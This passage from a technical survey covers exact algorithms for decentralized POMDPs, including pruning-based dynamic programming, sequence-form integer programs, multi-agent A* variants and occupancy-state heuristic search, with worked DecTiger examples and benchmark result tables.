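| 3 | 2,187 | 675 | at most 255 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | at most 195,075 | at most 65,535 |

The limits in the last column equal 2^(2^h) − 1, so they still grow doubly exponentially. A fifth round could create about 13 billion trees per agent.

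In a symposium version of the 2004 paper, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004) tested the method on a broadcast channel shared by two nodes. At every step, each node decides whether to send a message. The team earns 1 if a message gets through, but messages collide if both nodes send at once. On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, the planner reached depth 3 when it built every tree without pruning. With pruning, it completed depth 4 and kept about 1% of the 32,768 possible trees. The best pair of trees earned 3.89 out of a possible 4 when both nodes started with a message to send.

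### Trees that nobody needs

The planner prunes only after it has built and evaluated all the new trees. If agent *i* has |Qᵢ| trees, a full backup creates

|Aᵢ| · |Qᵢ|^|Ωᵢ|

new ones. In a version of Cooperative Box Pushing with four actions and five observations, only eight two-step trees per agent survive pruning. The next backup turns them into 4 × 8⁵ = 131,072. Storing a value for each pair of these trees in each of the problem's 100 states would take about 1.7 trillion numbers.

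Many of the trees that survive pruning are useless too, because a tree has to stay if it is best at any belief, including beliefs that the agents will never hold. In DecTiger, one of the 15 survivors is "listen, then open the door where you heard the tiger". It is the best reply if the agent thinks the two states are equally likely but is certain that its partner will listen once and then open the tiger's door. The reward is −50 if both agents open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors, so the agent does best to try to open the tiger's door as well. A good joint policy would never put the agents in this position, but the planner has not yet chosen the earlier actions that would rule it out.

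In return, the planner gets trees that contain an optimal joint policy for every possible starting distribution. This is wasteful when b₀ is known. Szer and Charpillet (2006), in *Point-based Dynamic Programming for DEC-POMDPs*, instead compute the relevant beliefs and avoid the linear programs. But finding those beliefs requires considering the other agents' possible policies, which takes doubly exponential time in the worst case (Amato, Dibangoye and Zilberstein, 2009, *Incremental Policy Generation for Finite-Horizon DEC-POMDPs*).

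### Incremental policy generation

Amato and colleagues build fewer trees by ruling out states that are inconsistent with an agent's action and observation. For example, an agent that sees a wall on its right can rule out every position without a wall there, even if it doesn't know where it is. For each action *a* and observation *o*, their planner finds the set S′ of states that could follow from any previous state and any actions by the other agents. It then runs the pruning test on the agent's current trees using only the states in S′, and keeps the trees that survive as a set Qᵢ^(a,o). New trees that start with *a* can continue after *o* only with a tree from that set. The number of new trees that start with *a* is therefore the product of the sizes of these sets, one for each observation, instead of |Qᵢ|^|Ωᵢ|.

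Suppose an agent has three trees and two possible observations. After action a₁, two states are possible if the agent receives the first observation, and all three trees are useful. Only one state is possible if it receives the second, and a single tree is always best in that state. The planner then builds 3 × 1 = 3 trees that start with a₁, while a full backup would build 3 × 3 = 9.

This loses nothing, because the planner leaves out a tree after *a* and *o* only if some mixture of the remaining trees does at least as well in every state that could follow. Any larger tree that uses the omitted tree there is therefore also unnecessary. The planner still runs the ordinary pruning test on the new trees afterwards.

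If the starting distribution b₀ is known, the planner can narrow the possible states further by tracing which states each of the agent's own histories could lead to from b₀. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so Amato and colleagues used this information in their experiments only for trees that start in the first half of the problem.

They gave each dynamic programming method 2 gigabytes of memory and two hours. "Failed" means that it ran out of one or the other:

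| Problem | Horizon | Full backups | Incremental | Incremental, known start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting on a 3 × 3 grid | 3 | Failed | 16 s | 17 s |
| | 4 | Failed | 42 s | 53 s |
| | 5 | Failed | Failed | 600 s |
| Cooperative Box Pushing | 2 | 14 s | 2 s | 1 s |
| | 3 | Failed | 1,159 s | 6 s |
| | 4 | Failed | Failed | 1,138 s |
| Stochastic Mars Rover | 2 | Failed | Failed | 83 s |
| | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |

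For three-step Box Pushing, incremental generation built at most 320 trees per agent instead of 131,072. With a known start, it built six. The best heuristic search of 2009 builds policies from the first step forwards. Incremental generation reached longer horizons than that search on the first two problems, but the search solved the Mars Rover problem for four steps.

The savings depend on observations that rule out states. In DecTiger, hearing the tiger on the left makes "tiger right" less likely but not impossible, so S′ contains both states after listening, and the planner still has to build all the listening trees.

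More recently, Karabulut and Braun studied how to handle larger teams when agents are interchangeable, so that only the number of agents following each tree matters. With 12 agents and eight trees, there are about 69 billion ways to assign trees to agents but only 50,388 combinations of counts. For a fixed horizon and a fixed number of groups of interchangeable agents, their dynamic programming takes time polynomial in the number of agents. With only two agents, as in DecTiger, they find that counting isn't worth the overhead.

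### Choosing sequences instead of trees

Different policy trees share most of their contents, so a planner can avoid listing them separately. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2007) describes each policy by the sequences of actions and observations it can produce. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel had already used this representation, called the sequence form, to solve games.

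A sequence alternates actions and observations and ends with an action, such as "listen, hear left, open right". Each sequence *p* of agent *i* has a weight xᵢ(p), which is 1 if the policy includes the sequence and 0 if not. Two kinds of equation make the weights describe a valid policy:

Σₐ xᵢ(a) = 1

xᵢ(p) = Σₐ xᵢ(poa) for every observation *o* and every sequence *p* with fewer than *h* actions

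where poa is the sequence *p* followed by *o* and then *a*. According to the first equation, the agent chooses one action at the start. According to the others, if the policy includes *p*, the agent chooses exactly one action after each observation that could follow.

Each added step multiplies the number of full-length sequences by |Aᵢ| · |Ωᵢ|, so this number grows only exponentially with the horizon. In four-step DecTiger, each agent has 777 sequences, 648 of them full-length, compared with more than 14 million policy trees. A policy uses eight of the full-length sequences, one for each series of three sounds.

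### Making the products linear

The value of a joint policy is a sum over pairs of full-length sequences, one from each agent:

V = Σ ν(p₁, p₂) · x₁(p₁) · x₂(p₂)

Here ν(p₁, p₂) is the probability of the observations in the two sequences, given the actions, multiplied by the team's expected total reward if they occur. In two-step DecTiger, for example, suppose both agents listen, hear "left" and open the right-hand door. The probability that both hear "left" is 0.3725, and the expected total reward in that case is about 15.89, so ν is 5.9175.

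The products of weights cause trouble. Because of them, a solver that keeps improving the weights can get stuck at a local maximum, much like a planner that improves one agent at a time. Aras and colleagues therefore replace each product with a new variable, y(p₁, p₂), and maximise

Σ ν(p₁, p₂) · y(p₁, p₂)

They then need linear equations that force each *y* to equal the product it replaces. If agent 1's policy includes p₁, that sequence can occur alongside each of the |Ω₂|^(h−1) full-length sequences in agent 2's policy. So for every full-length p₁,

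Σ y(p₁, p₂) = |Ω₂|^(h−1) · x₁(p₁)

where the sum runs over p₂, and a matching equation holds for every full-length p₂. If either agent's weight is 0, the equations make *y* 0 for every pair containing that sequence. For a p₁ that the policy includes, exactly |Ω₂|^(h−1) of the *y* variables can then be above 0, and they have to add up to |Ω₂|^(h−1). If none of them can exceed 1, they must all equal 1.

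That upper limit is essential, although the 2007 paper leaves it out of its final program. Suppose both agents listen once and then open the door away from the sound. This joint policy has a true value of −14.175. Without the limit, a solver could give a weight of 2 to each of the two pairs in which the agents hear the same side, and 0 to each of the two in which they hear different sides. These weights satisfy every equation and give a total of 23.67, but even the best joint policy has a value of only −4. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (Aras and Dutech, 2010) includes the limit and proves that every solution to the program is an optimal joint policy.

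Only the weights of full-length sequences must be restricted to 0 or 1, since the equations then determine the rest. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, which solvers handle by branch and bound. They first let the restricted weights take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an upper bound on the best total. They then fix one weight at 0 or 1, solve again, and drop any branch whose bound is no better than a solution already found.

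The worst-case running time can still be doubly exponential in the horizon, because the number of restricted weights grows exponentially with the horizon and branch and bound can take time exponential in that number. Four-step DecTiger already has 1,296 restricted weights and 419,904 *y* variables.

### How far the solvers got

In 2007, Aras and colleagues ran their program with a commercial solver, CPLEX, on a 3.4 gigahertz Pentium 4. They compared it with the times that other researchers had reported for dynamic programming:

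| Problem | Horizon | Dynamic programming | Basic integer program | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 3 | 5 s | 0.86 s | 0.84 s |
| | 4 | About 1,000 s | 900 s | 10.2 s |
| | 5 | Not reported | Out of memory | 25 s |
| DecTiger | 3 | Not reported | 3.7 s | 3.5 s |
| | 4 | Not reported | Over 30 minutes | 72 s |

Szer and Charpillet's point-based method had needed several hours for four-step DecTiger and about 100,000 seconds for the five-step broadcast channel.

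Much of the speed came from two additions to the basic program. The first removes sequences that an agent never needs, using a test like the one for trees. This test eliminated about 75% of each agent's sequences in the five-step broadcast problem but none in DecTiger. The second gives the solver a bound on the optimal value in advance. For four-step DecTiger, the team can follow the best three-step policy, worth 5.19, and then listen once more for −2, so the optimum is at least 3.19. The solver finished in 72 seconds with that bound but timed out without it.

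Aras and Dutech later derived another program from the fact that an optimal joint policy is also a Nash equilibrium. It assigns each sequence a regret, which is the reward an agent gives up by following that sequence instead of its best reply. Every sequence must have zero weight or zero regret, and the solver picks the highest-value joint policy that meets this condition. This program is slightly smaller than the original for two agents but larger for three or more.

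By 2010, heuristic search had overtaken both methods on most benchmarks. Aras and Dutech found that their integer programs beat dynamic programming but were generally slower than heuristic search, although they were ten to a hundred times faster on a few problems.

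## How does heuristic search find an optimal joint policy?

Heuristic search builds joint policies forwards from the first step, starting with the known distribution b₀, so it spends no time on situations the team can never reach. It also stops extending a partial policy if an optimistic estimate of its value is below the value of a complete policy already found.

The method adapts A∗, a shortest-path algorithm from 1968. In *MAA∗*, Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012) describe the first version for Dec-POMDPs, multi-agent A∗ (MAA∗), which they originally presented in 2005.

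### Partial policies and estimates

MAA∗ searches a tree of partial joint policies. A node at depth *t* contains decision rules for the first *t* steps, and each of its children adds one joint decision rule for the next step. The nodes at depth *h* are complete joint policies.

Every node φ has an estimate

V̂(φ) = V(φ) + H(φ)

where V(φ) is the expected reward over the steps that φ covers and H(φ) is a heuristic for the steps that remain. The heuristic has to be admissible, which here means that it is never too low. (In path-finding, A∗ minimises a distance, so its estimates must never be too high.) For a complete policy, H is zero and the estimate is the true value.

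The planner keeps a list of open nodes and repeats three steps:

1. Take the node with the highest estimate off the list.
2. If it is a complete policy, return it and stop.
3. Otherwise, create its children, estimate their values and add them to the list.

A simple heuristic is to pretend that the agents will see the state at every remaining step. In DecTiger they would then earn 20 each time. With a horizon of two, the nine possible first moves look like this:

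| First joint action | Number of such actions | Expected reward | Estimate for two steps | Best value really possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both listen | 1 | −2 | 18 | −4 |
| Both open the same door | 2 | −15 | 5 | −17 |
| One listens, the other opens a door | 4 | −46 | −26 | −48 |
| They open different doors | 2 | −100 | −80 | −102 |

The planner starts with "both listen" and creates its 81 children. The best of them, listening again, is worth −4. The planner can't stop yet, because the two nodes where both agents open the same door still have estimates of 5. It expands both, finds nothing better than −17, and returns the policy worth −4, since every other estimate is lower. This takes 9 + 3 × 81 = 252 evaluations, the number Szer and colleagues report, compared with 729 for brute force.

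### Why the answer is optimal

Koops (2024), in *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*, gives a short proof. Whenever the planner removes an unfinished node from the list, it adds all of that node's children. Until the search ends, every complete policy is therefore either on the list or below some node on it. Suppose the planner now selects a complete policy π\*, and let π be any other complete policy, at or below an open node φ. Then

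V(π\*) = V̂(π\*) ≥ V̂(φ) ≥ V(π)

The first inequality holds because the planner always selects the highest estimate, and the second because the heuristic is admissible.

By the same reasoning, the highest estimate on the list is always an upper bound on the value of the best joint policy, even if the planner runs out of time. Approximate planners can use such bounds to check their results, but *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗* (2024) notes that the only existing heuristic that scales to the long horizons the paper considers is the one that reveals the state.

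A loose heuristic makes the search expand more nodes, but the policy it finds is still optimal. Koops shows that if estimates never rise from parent to child, A∗ must expand every node whose estimate is above the optimal value and never expands one whose estimate is below it.

### Too many children

If every agent has |A| actions and |Ω| observations, a node at depth *t* has

|A|^(n|Ω|^t)

children, one for each joint decision rule. In DecTiger, a node at depth 4 already has about 1.9 × 10^15.

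Even a perfect heuristic can't avoid this growth in the basic algorithm, because the planner must expand at least one node at depth h − 1. In DecTiger, that node has nine times as many children as there are joint policies for h − 1 steps. Seuken and Zilberstein therefore concluded that MAA∗ could plan at most one step further than brute force.

In the first experiments, Szer and colleagues used a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory and solved DecTiger for four steps by evaluating about 945 million of the 2.1 × 10^14 pairs of policies. Their four-step runs took up to several hours. On the four-step broadcast channel, MAA∗ found the optimal policy within a few minutes and spent the rest of its time proving that nothing was better. Memory was less of a problem than in dynamic programming, since the list for the broadcast channel never held more than 1,038 pairs.

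### Tighter estimates

We can get an admissible heuristic by solving an easier problem in which the agents know more than they will in the original. Since agents can ignore extra information, the optimal value of the easier problem is at least as high as that of the original. In the formulation by Koops and colleagues, each heuristic drops some of the constraints that make an agent act the same way in joint histories it can't tell apart.

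Take DecTiger with three steps, and suppose that both agents listen first. Different assumptions about what they learn after that give these estimates:

| What the agents learn | Usual name | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The state, at every remaining step | Q_MDP | 38 |
| The state once, then only their own observations | Recursive MAA∗ | 16 |
| Everyone's observations, immediately | Q_POMDP | 13.02 |
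| Everyone's observations, one step late | Q_BG | 8.82 |
| Everyone's first observation, then only their own | Recursive, in RS-MAA∗ | 8.82 |
| Only their own observations | True value | 5.19 |

Q_MDP is always at least as loose a bound as Q_POMDP, which is at least as loose as Q_BG. A recursive heuristic reveals information once and then leaves the agents with only their private observations. The planner solves the smaller Dec-POMDP that remains by running the same search again.

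The last two estimates happen to be equal in this short example. Over longer horizons, the agents keep receiving new information under Q_BG but not under the recursive heuristic. Koops and colleagues prove that their recursive heuristic is never looser than Q_POMDP. It is also never looser than Q_BG if the agents share only the observations up to one step before the node's current step. The guarantee relative to Q_BG no longer holds if they also share the latest observation.

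Tighter estimates take more computation. Q_MDP takes time proportional to the horizon and needs one number for each state, joint action and step. Q_POMDP and Q_BG may need exponentially many numbers. The computation for Q_BG also grows exponentially with the number of observations per agent. In the Mars Rover problem, where two agents each have six actions and eight observations, this adds a factor of 6^16, or about 2.8 trillion.

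### Merging histories

Oliehoek and colleagues reduced the number of children by merging histories that call for the same behaviour. Agent *i* can treat two of its histories, ōᵢ and ōᵢ′, as one if

Pr(s, ō₋ᵢ | ōᵢ) = Pr(s, ō₋ᵢ | ōᵢ′)

for every state *s* and every combination of the other agents' histories, ō₋ᵢ. The probabilities depend on the partial policy so far, so the planner has to check which histories it can merge at each node.

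Suppose both agents in DecTiger have listened twice. An agent that heard "left, right" and one that heard "right, left" both consider the two states equally likely. They also assign the same probability to each of the partner's possible histories, such as 37.25% to hearing "left" twice. These two histories can therefore be clustered together, which leaves each agent with three clusters instead of four histories and reduces the number of joint decision rules from 6,561 to 3⁶ = 729. If the agents keep listening, only the number of times they heard "left" matters, so after 11 sounds an agent has 12 clusters instead of 2,048 histories.

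Merging loses nothing because, once the partners' policies are fixed, an agent's best reply depends only on its beliefs about the state and the partners' histories. Two histories that satisfy the condition therefore have the same best reply, whatever policies the partners follow from then on. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since other histories might also be mergeable under a particular partner policy, but the planner hasn't computed that policy yet.

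If two histories satisfy the condition, they still satisfy it after the agent takes the same action and receives the same observation. The planner can therefore extend the clusters from the previous step and merge again, without listing all the original histories.

### Creating children only when needed

Most children have low estimates, and the planner never returns to them. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore have the planner create children one at a time, from the highest estimate down. After creating a child, the planner puts the parent back on the list with that child's estimate, which is an upper bound for the remaining children.

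Suppose the root has an estimate of 7 and its best child has an estimate of 6. The planner creates that child and lowers the root's estimate to 6. It then expands the child, whose best child has an estimate of 4. The root now has the highest estimate on the list, so the planner goes back to it and creates its second-best child, with an estimate of 5.5.

The planner finds the children in this order by running a second A∗ search over decision rules for the current step. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the main search selects the same partial policies in the same order as it would if it created every child. They call the full method GMAA∗-ICE, for generalised MAA∗ with incremental clustering and expansion.

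With 2 gigabytes of memory and a limit of one hour, the search times for DecTiger were as follows, not counting the time to compute the heuristic:

| Horizon | Neither improvement | Clustering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 563 s | 0.27 s | 0.01 s or less |
| 5 | Out of memory | 21 s | 0.02 s |
| 6 | Not reported | Out of memory | 46 s |

In the same comparison, dynamic programming with incremental policy generation took 2,286 seconds to solve four steps, and an integer program exceeded the time limit. GMAA∗-ICE also solved a firefighting problem with six agents, though only for two steps.

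Both improvements have limits. Some histories don't merge, and at late steps the inner search has to solve a large problem before it can produce the first child. On several benchmarks, computing and storing Q_BG was the bottleneck. In the Hotel problem, where travel agents send customers to hotels with limited space, this stopped GMAA∗-ICE at nine steps in 2013. With a better way of computing Q_BG, GMAA∗-ICE reached 2,000 steps in tests by Koops and colleagues.

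### One action for one history

RS-MAA∗, the recursive small-step version by Koops and colleagues, splits the choice of a joint decision rule into many smaller choices. Each level of its search tree assigns one action to one agent's history, so a node has at most |A| children. The planner goes through the histories step by step, and within each step agent by agent. But the depth of the tree grows exponentially with the horizon instead of linearly. For 12-step DecTiger, the tree would have 8,190 levels if no histories merged.

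Suppose both agents have listened once. Classical MAA∗ creates 81 children, one for each way of assigning actions to the four local histories. In an example from Koops and colleagues, the small-step planner expands six nodes and creates three children from each. Of these 18 new nodes, 12 lack at least one of the four actions and six have a complete joint decision rule.

The small-step tree saves work when estimates rule out a branch after one or two choices. It still contains all the same complete policies, and expanding every branch in this example would create 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 nodes, which is more than 81. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* reports that a planner that goes straight down the tree creates 24 nodes at the next step and 48 at the step after that, while classical MAA∗ creates 6,561 and about 43 million.

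Good estimates are therefore essential. RS-MAA∗ computes its recursive estimates during the search, and only for the nodes it creates. By default, it reveals at most the first three joint observations. Revealing fewer gives a tighter estimate but leaves longer subproblems to solve. Revealing more as the search goes deeper can push a child node's estimate above its parent's, so RS-MAA∗ keeps the lower of the two.

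The planner doesn't have to finish the subproblems either. It stops each one after 200 nodes and uses the highest estimate still on that subproblem's list, which is an upper bound, for the reason given above. It stops sooner if the estimate has fallen far below the parent's, since it is unlikely to need that node again soon. At the final step, once every other agent's actions are fixed, the last agent's best action for one history doesn't depend on its actions for the others, so the planner can pick the best action for each history directly.

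### How far exact search gets

Koops and colleagues compared RS-MAA∗ with GMAA∗-ICE on standard benchmarks, allowing each run one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory. They ran RS-MAA∗ with two settings and GMAA∗-ICE with three heuristics. The table gives the longest horizon that each method solved with any of these, and its best time there:

| Problem | GMAA∗-ICE | RS-MAA∗ |
|---|---|---|
| DecTiger | 6 (16 s) | 12 (762 s) |
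| Mars Rover | 4 (8 s) | 9 (160 s) |
| Cooperative Box Pushing | 4 (131 s) | 4 (9 s) |
| Small grid | 4 (5 s) | 6 (96 s) |
| 3 × 3 grid | 5 (3 s) | 6 (12 s) |
| Firefighting, three houses | 7 (33 s) | 6 (281 s) |
| Firefighting, four houses | 3 (567 s) | 4 (137 s) |
| Recycling robots | 80 (68 s) | 1,500 (113 s) |
| Hotel | 2,000 (832 s) | 2,000 (557 s) |
| Broadcast channel | 500 (385 s) | 500 (3,016 s) |

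The optimal value for 12-step DecTiger is 20.76325, four times the optimal value for three steps, so repeating the optimal three-step policy four times is optimal. A person might guess that policy quickly, but the planner has to prove that no other policy has a higher value.

RS-MAA∗ does well on DecTiger partly because opening a door resets the problem. Under a good policy, observations the agents shared in the first few steps soon become irrelevant, so the estimates for later steps are very tight. Q_BG reveals observations throughout, so its estimates stay too high.

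Koops and colleagues also switched off parts of RS-MAA∗ to see which ones mattered. These are the times for DecTiger in seconds:

| Version | Horizon 7 | Horizon 8 | Horizon 10 | Horizon 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2 | 2 | 628 | 762 |
| No merging of histories | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| No limit of 200 nodes | 2 | 31 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
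| No stopping after a large fall | 2 | 3 | 630 | 1,129 |
| Reveals at most one joint observation | 293 | 3,355 | Over an hour | Over an hour |
| Reveals at most two | 5 | 15 | Over an hour | Over an hour |
| No shortcut at the last step | 2 | 2 | 2,453 | 1,296 |

Merging histories is essential here. The tightest heuristic is also the slowest, because its subproblems are almost as hard as the original problem. The best setting varies. With its default settings, RS-MAA∗ runs out of memory on Box Pushing at five steps, but it solves that horizon in six seconds if it reveals at most two joint observations.

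GMAA∗-ICE still outperforms RS-MAA∗ on the broadcast channel and on firefighting with three houses. On the broadcast channel, Q_BG is already tight, so RS-MAA∗ takes extra time to compute its estimates for little gain. Lowering the limit to 25 nodes per subproblem lets RS-MAA∗ solve 2,000 steps in 1,342 seconds. In firefighting, histories hardly merge at a horizon of five, and RS-MAA∗ has to solve subproblems of that length whenever it plans for a longer horizon.

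### Why some problems allow very long horizons

A horizon of 1,500 would be infeasible if the number of clusters kept growing, but in the recycling robots problem, Oliehoek and colleagues found at most four pairs of clusters at any step. If each robot has two clusters and three actions, there are 81 joint decision rules per step, however long the horizon is.

On the broadcast channel, each agent has only one cluster, because its observations reveal only the joint action just taken, which it can already work out from the joint policy. A policy is then effectively a list of actions. In the Hotel problem, each agent has at most four clusters, because it sees its own local state, which has four possible values and doesn't depend on the other agent.

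Merging histories can make a longer horizon easier to solve than a shorter one. In the firefighting problem with three houses, the best six-step policy first sends both agents to the middle house, where together they are certain to put out the fire. They then learn nothing new from their observations, and the planner had an average of ten pairs of clusters left at the last step. The best five-step policy sends the agents to different houses, and all 256 pairs of histories at the last step remain distinct. With clustering but without incremental expansion, the planner of Oliehoek and colleagues ran out of memory on the five-step problem but solved the six-step problem in 0.08 seconds.

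These results are consistent with NEXP-completeness. In the tiling construction, any two locations differ in at least one bit, and the process may have stored that bit. No two location histories therefore give an agent the same beliefs, so none merge. For general Dec-POMDPs, Oliehoek and colleagues know of no way, other than running the clustering algorithm, to predict how many histories will merge.

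In 2026, *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, which extends RS-MAA∗ to agents that sometimes communicate, still described RS-MAA∗ as the state of the art for exact solutions. In new runs on a faster machine, RS-MAA∗ solved ten-step DecTiger in 271 seconds, but with the default settings it again ran out of memory on five-step Box Pushing. Planners that accept a small error can handle longer horizons on some of these problems. In 2016, FB-HSVI, which treats the whole team as one decision-maker, came within 0.01 of the optimum on ten-step Box Pushing.

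## Can the whole team be planned for as if it were one decision-maker?

A planner can treat a team as one decision-maker by choosing decision rules instead of actions. It plans before the agents start, so it has no access to their observations. For each time step, it picks a rule for every agent to apply later to whatever that agent has observed. Control theorists call this the designer's approach, and Sinha and colleagues trace it to Hans Witsenhausen in 1973.

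Single-agent methods need a summary of the past, such as the belief in a POMDP. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, set three conditions for a summary that can replace the full past:

1. The decision-maker can compute it from what it knows.
2. The summary and the current choice determine the probabilities of the next summary.
3. The summary and the current choice determine the expected reward.

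In a team, an agent's expected reward depends on the rules its partners follow as well as on the state, so a belief about the state alone isn't enough for it to choose its best action. A single planner for the whole team avoids this problem because it chooses every agent's rules.

### The occupancy state

The summary that the planner needs is the occupancy state, which Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, write as ξ. For every state *s* and joint history **ō**, ξ(s, **ō**) is the probability that the environment is in *s* and the agents have observed **ō**, given the rules chosen so far. At the start it is just b₀ with empty histories. If the planner then chooses a joint decision rule δ, the team's expected reward for that step is

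R(ξ, δ) = Σ ξ(s, **ō**) · R(s, δ(**ō**))

where the sum runs over all states and joint histories. The next occupancy state is

ξ′(s′, **ōo**) = Σₛ ξ(s, **ō**) · Pr(s′ | s, **a**) · Pr(**o** | **a**, s′), with **a** = δ(**ō**)

Unlike the belief update, this formula has no denominator, because the planner has no observation to condition on. It keeps every possibility, weighted by its probability. Chance still affects what happens to the agents, but the planner can work out exactly which occupancy state each rule leads to. If P(ξ, δ) is that next occupancy state, the best value from step *t* onwards satisfies

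V\*ₜ(ξ) = max over δ of [ R(ξ, δ) + V\*ₜ₊₁(P(ξ, δ)) ]

where V\* is zero after the last step. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that solving this equation from b₀ gives an optimal joint policy for the original Dec-POMDP. (Their histories also include past actions, which deterministic policies make redundant.) The agents' information stays private because δ has to consist of a separate rule for each agent, so no agent's action can depend on what its partner heard.

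Suppose both agents in DecTiger listen at the first step. The team loses 2, and the next occupancy state has eight entries:

| | Both hear "left" | Agent 1 hears "left", agent 2 "right" | Agent 1 hears "right", agent 2 "left" | Both hear "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger left | 0.36125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.01125 |
| Tiger right | 0.01125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.36125 |

The first entry is 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85. If each agent now opens the door away from the sound, the reward formula gives

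2 × (0.36125 × 20 − 0.01125 × 50) − 4 × 0.06375 × 100 = −12.175

which is the same average as before.

If at least one agent opens a door at the first step instead, all eight entries are 0.125, whichever door it is and whoever opens it. The nine possible first moves therefore lead to only two occupancy states, so the planner has to find the best continuation only twice. MAA∗ has a separate node for each of the nine moves, because its nodes store the decision rules.

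An occupancy state differs from a belief in that the agents never use it while they act and it grows with every observation. In DecTiger it has 2 × 4^t entries after *t* observations, or more than eight million by the last decision of a 12-step game. In *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012), Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec had already used a smaller version, a distribution over states alone, which is enough for Dec-MDPs whose agents don't affect one another's states or observations.

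### Reusing values

Once the planner has fixed all the remaining rules, each state and joint history has a fixed value V(s, **ō**), and the team's expected remaining reward is Σ ξ(s, **ō**) · V(s, **ō**), which is linear in ξ. There are finitely many ways to choose the remaining rules, and the optimal value at each ξ is the highest of the corresponding linear functions. The optimal value is therefore piecewise linear and convex in ξ, which means its graph consists of flat pieces that together form a bowl.

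DecTiger with one step left and empty histories shows the shape. Let *p* be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Three of the nine joint actions are best for some value of *p*:

- If both agents listen, they earn −2.
- If both open the right door, they earn 20p − 50(1 − p) = 70p − 50.
- If both open the left door, they earn 20 − 70p.

The optimal value falls from 20 at p = 0 to −2 at about p = 0.31, stays there until about p = 0.69, and rises back to 20 at p = 1.

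This shape lets a planner reuse results from one occupancy state at others. The linear function for a set of remaining rules gives the value the team can achieve with those rules from any occupancy state, which is a lower bound on the optimal value there. Convexity provides upper bounds, because the optimal value at a mixture of two occupancy states is at most the same mixture of their optimal values. In the example, the optimal value is −1 at both p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, so it can't be above −1 at p = 0.5, where it is −2. In MAA∗, by contrast, an estimate applies only to the node for which the planner computed it.

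### Searching between two bounds

Dibangoye and colleagues use both kinds of bound in an algorithm called feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI). It extends a single-agent method from Smith and Simmons's *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2004). That earlier method handled a test problem with 12,545 states, more than ten times as many as most POMDP test problems had at the time.

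FB-HSVI starts with very loose bounds. For the upper bound, it pretends that the agents can see the state, and for the lower bound, it assumes the worst possible reward at every step. For ten-step DecTiger, this gives 200 and −1,010. The planner then repeats the following trial:

1. Start from b₀. At each occupancy state, choose the joint decision rule that looks best according to the upper bound, tighten the upper bound there, and move to the next occupancy state.
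2. Stop when the two bounds meet at the current occupancy state. Also stop if the reward so far plus the upper bound on the rest is no higher than the value of the best joint policy already found.
3. Go back along the path and tighten the lower bounds.

In a POMDP, the search also has to choose which observation to follow after each action. Here that choice is unnecessary because each rule leads to only one occupancy state.

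An actual joint policy always achieves the lower bound, so if the planner stops early, that policy's value is within U − L of the optimum, where U and L are the upper and lower bounds at b₀. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that FB-HSVI finds an optimal policy after finitely many trials. In their experiments, they stopped it once the gap was at most 0.01, so its results are ε-optimal with ε = 0.01.

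### Keeping only recent history

Occupancy states soon become too large to store, so FB-HSVI merges histories. One way to choose which to merge is the test from GMAA∗-ICE, which compares the beliefs that two histories give an agent. This comparison is slow, and values are hard to carry over from one occupancy state to another if each has its own set of clusters.

FB-HSVI instead keeps only the last *m* actions and observations of each history. It starts with *m* = 0 and increases *m* until any two histories that match on those also pass the belief test. If an agent opens a door at the first step of DecTiger, *m* = 0 is enough, because the sounds that follow carry no information. If both agents listen twice, *m* must be 2, since "left, left" and "right, left" end in the same sound but lead to different beliefs. FB-HSVI then keeps four histories per agent, whereas the belief test alone would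 merge "left, right" with "right, left" and leave three.

This merges fewer histories at any one occupancy state, but the same recent histories recur, so the planner usually stores fewer overall. For six-step DecTiger, FB-HSVI stored at most 30 joint histories, compared with up to 126 when it used the belief test. For the recycling robots, it stored at most 6 instead of 38.

As Dibangoye and colleagues define it, FB-HSVI increases *m*, the length of the histories it keeps, until nothing relevant is lost, up to the full history if necessary. They prove that this preserves an optimal joint policy. Sinha and colleagues write that FB-HSVI gives suboptimal solutions when important information lies further back than the histories it keeps, but that would be true of a planner that fixed *m* in advance.

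These are the longest horizons in their 2016 results:

| Problem | Horizon | Time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecTiger | 10 | 66 s | 15.18 |
| Cooperative Box Pushing | 10 | 294 s | 223.74 |
| Mars Rover | 10 | 63 s | 26.31 |
| Small grid | 10 | 581 s | 6.03 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 30 | 457 s | 24.33 |
| Broadcast channel | 100 | 473 s | 90.76 |
| Recycling robots | 100 | 3 s | 308.78 |

Ten-step Box Pushing has about 10^2,939,746 joint policies. Merging histories accounted for most of the improvement. Without merging, the same kind of search took 697 seconds instead of 0.3 to solve four steps of the recycling robots problem, and it solved no more than four steps of any benchmark.

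The DecTiger values are 4.80 for four steps, 9.99 for seven and 15.18 for ten, rising by 5.19, the value of the best three-step policy, with every three extra steps. A longer horizon can lower the value. The value for nine steps is 15.57, higher than for ten, because the agents can repeat the three-step policy exactly three times.

### A coordinator who knows what everyone knows

The planner so far has seen none of the agents' observations. If the agents share some of them, the planner can use those. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information, which is what every agent knows and knows that the others know. At each step, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action. The coordinator does not have to exist, because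 the prescriptions depend only on common information and each agent can work out its own.

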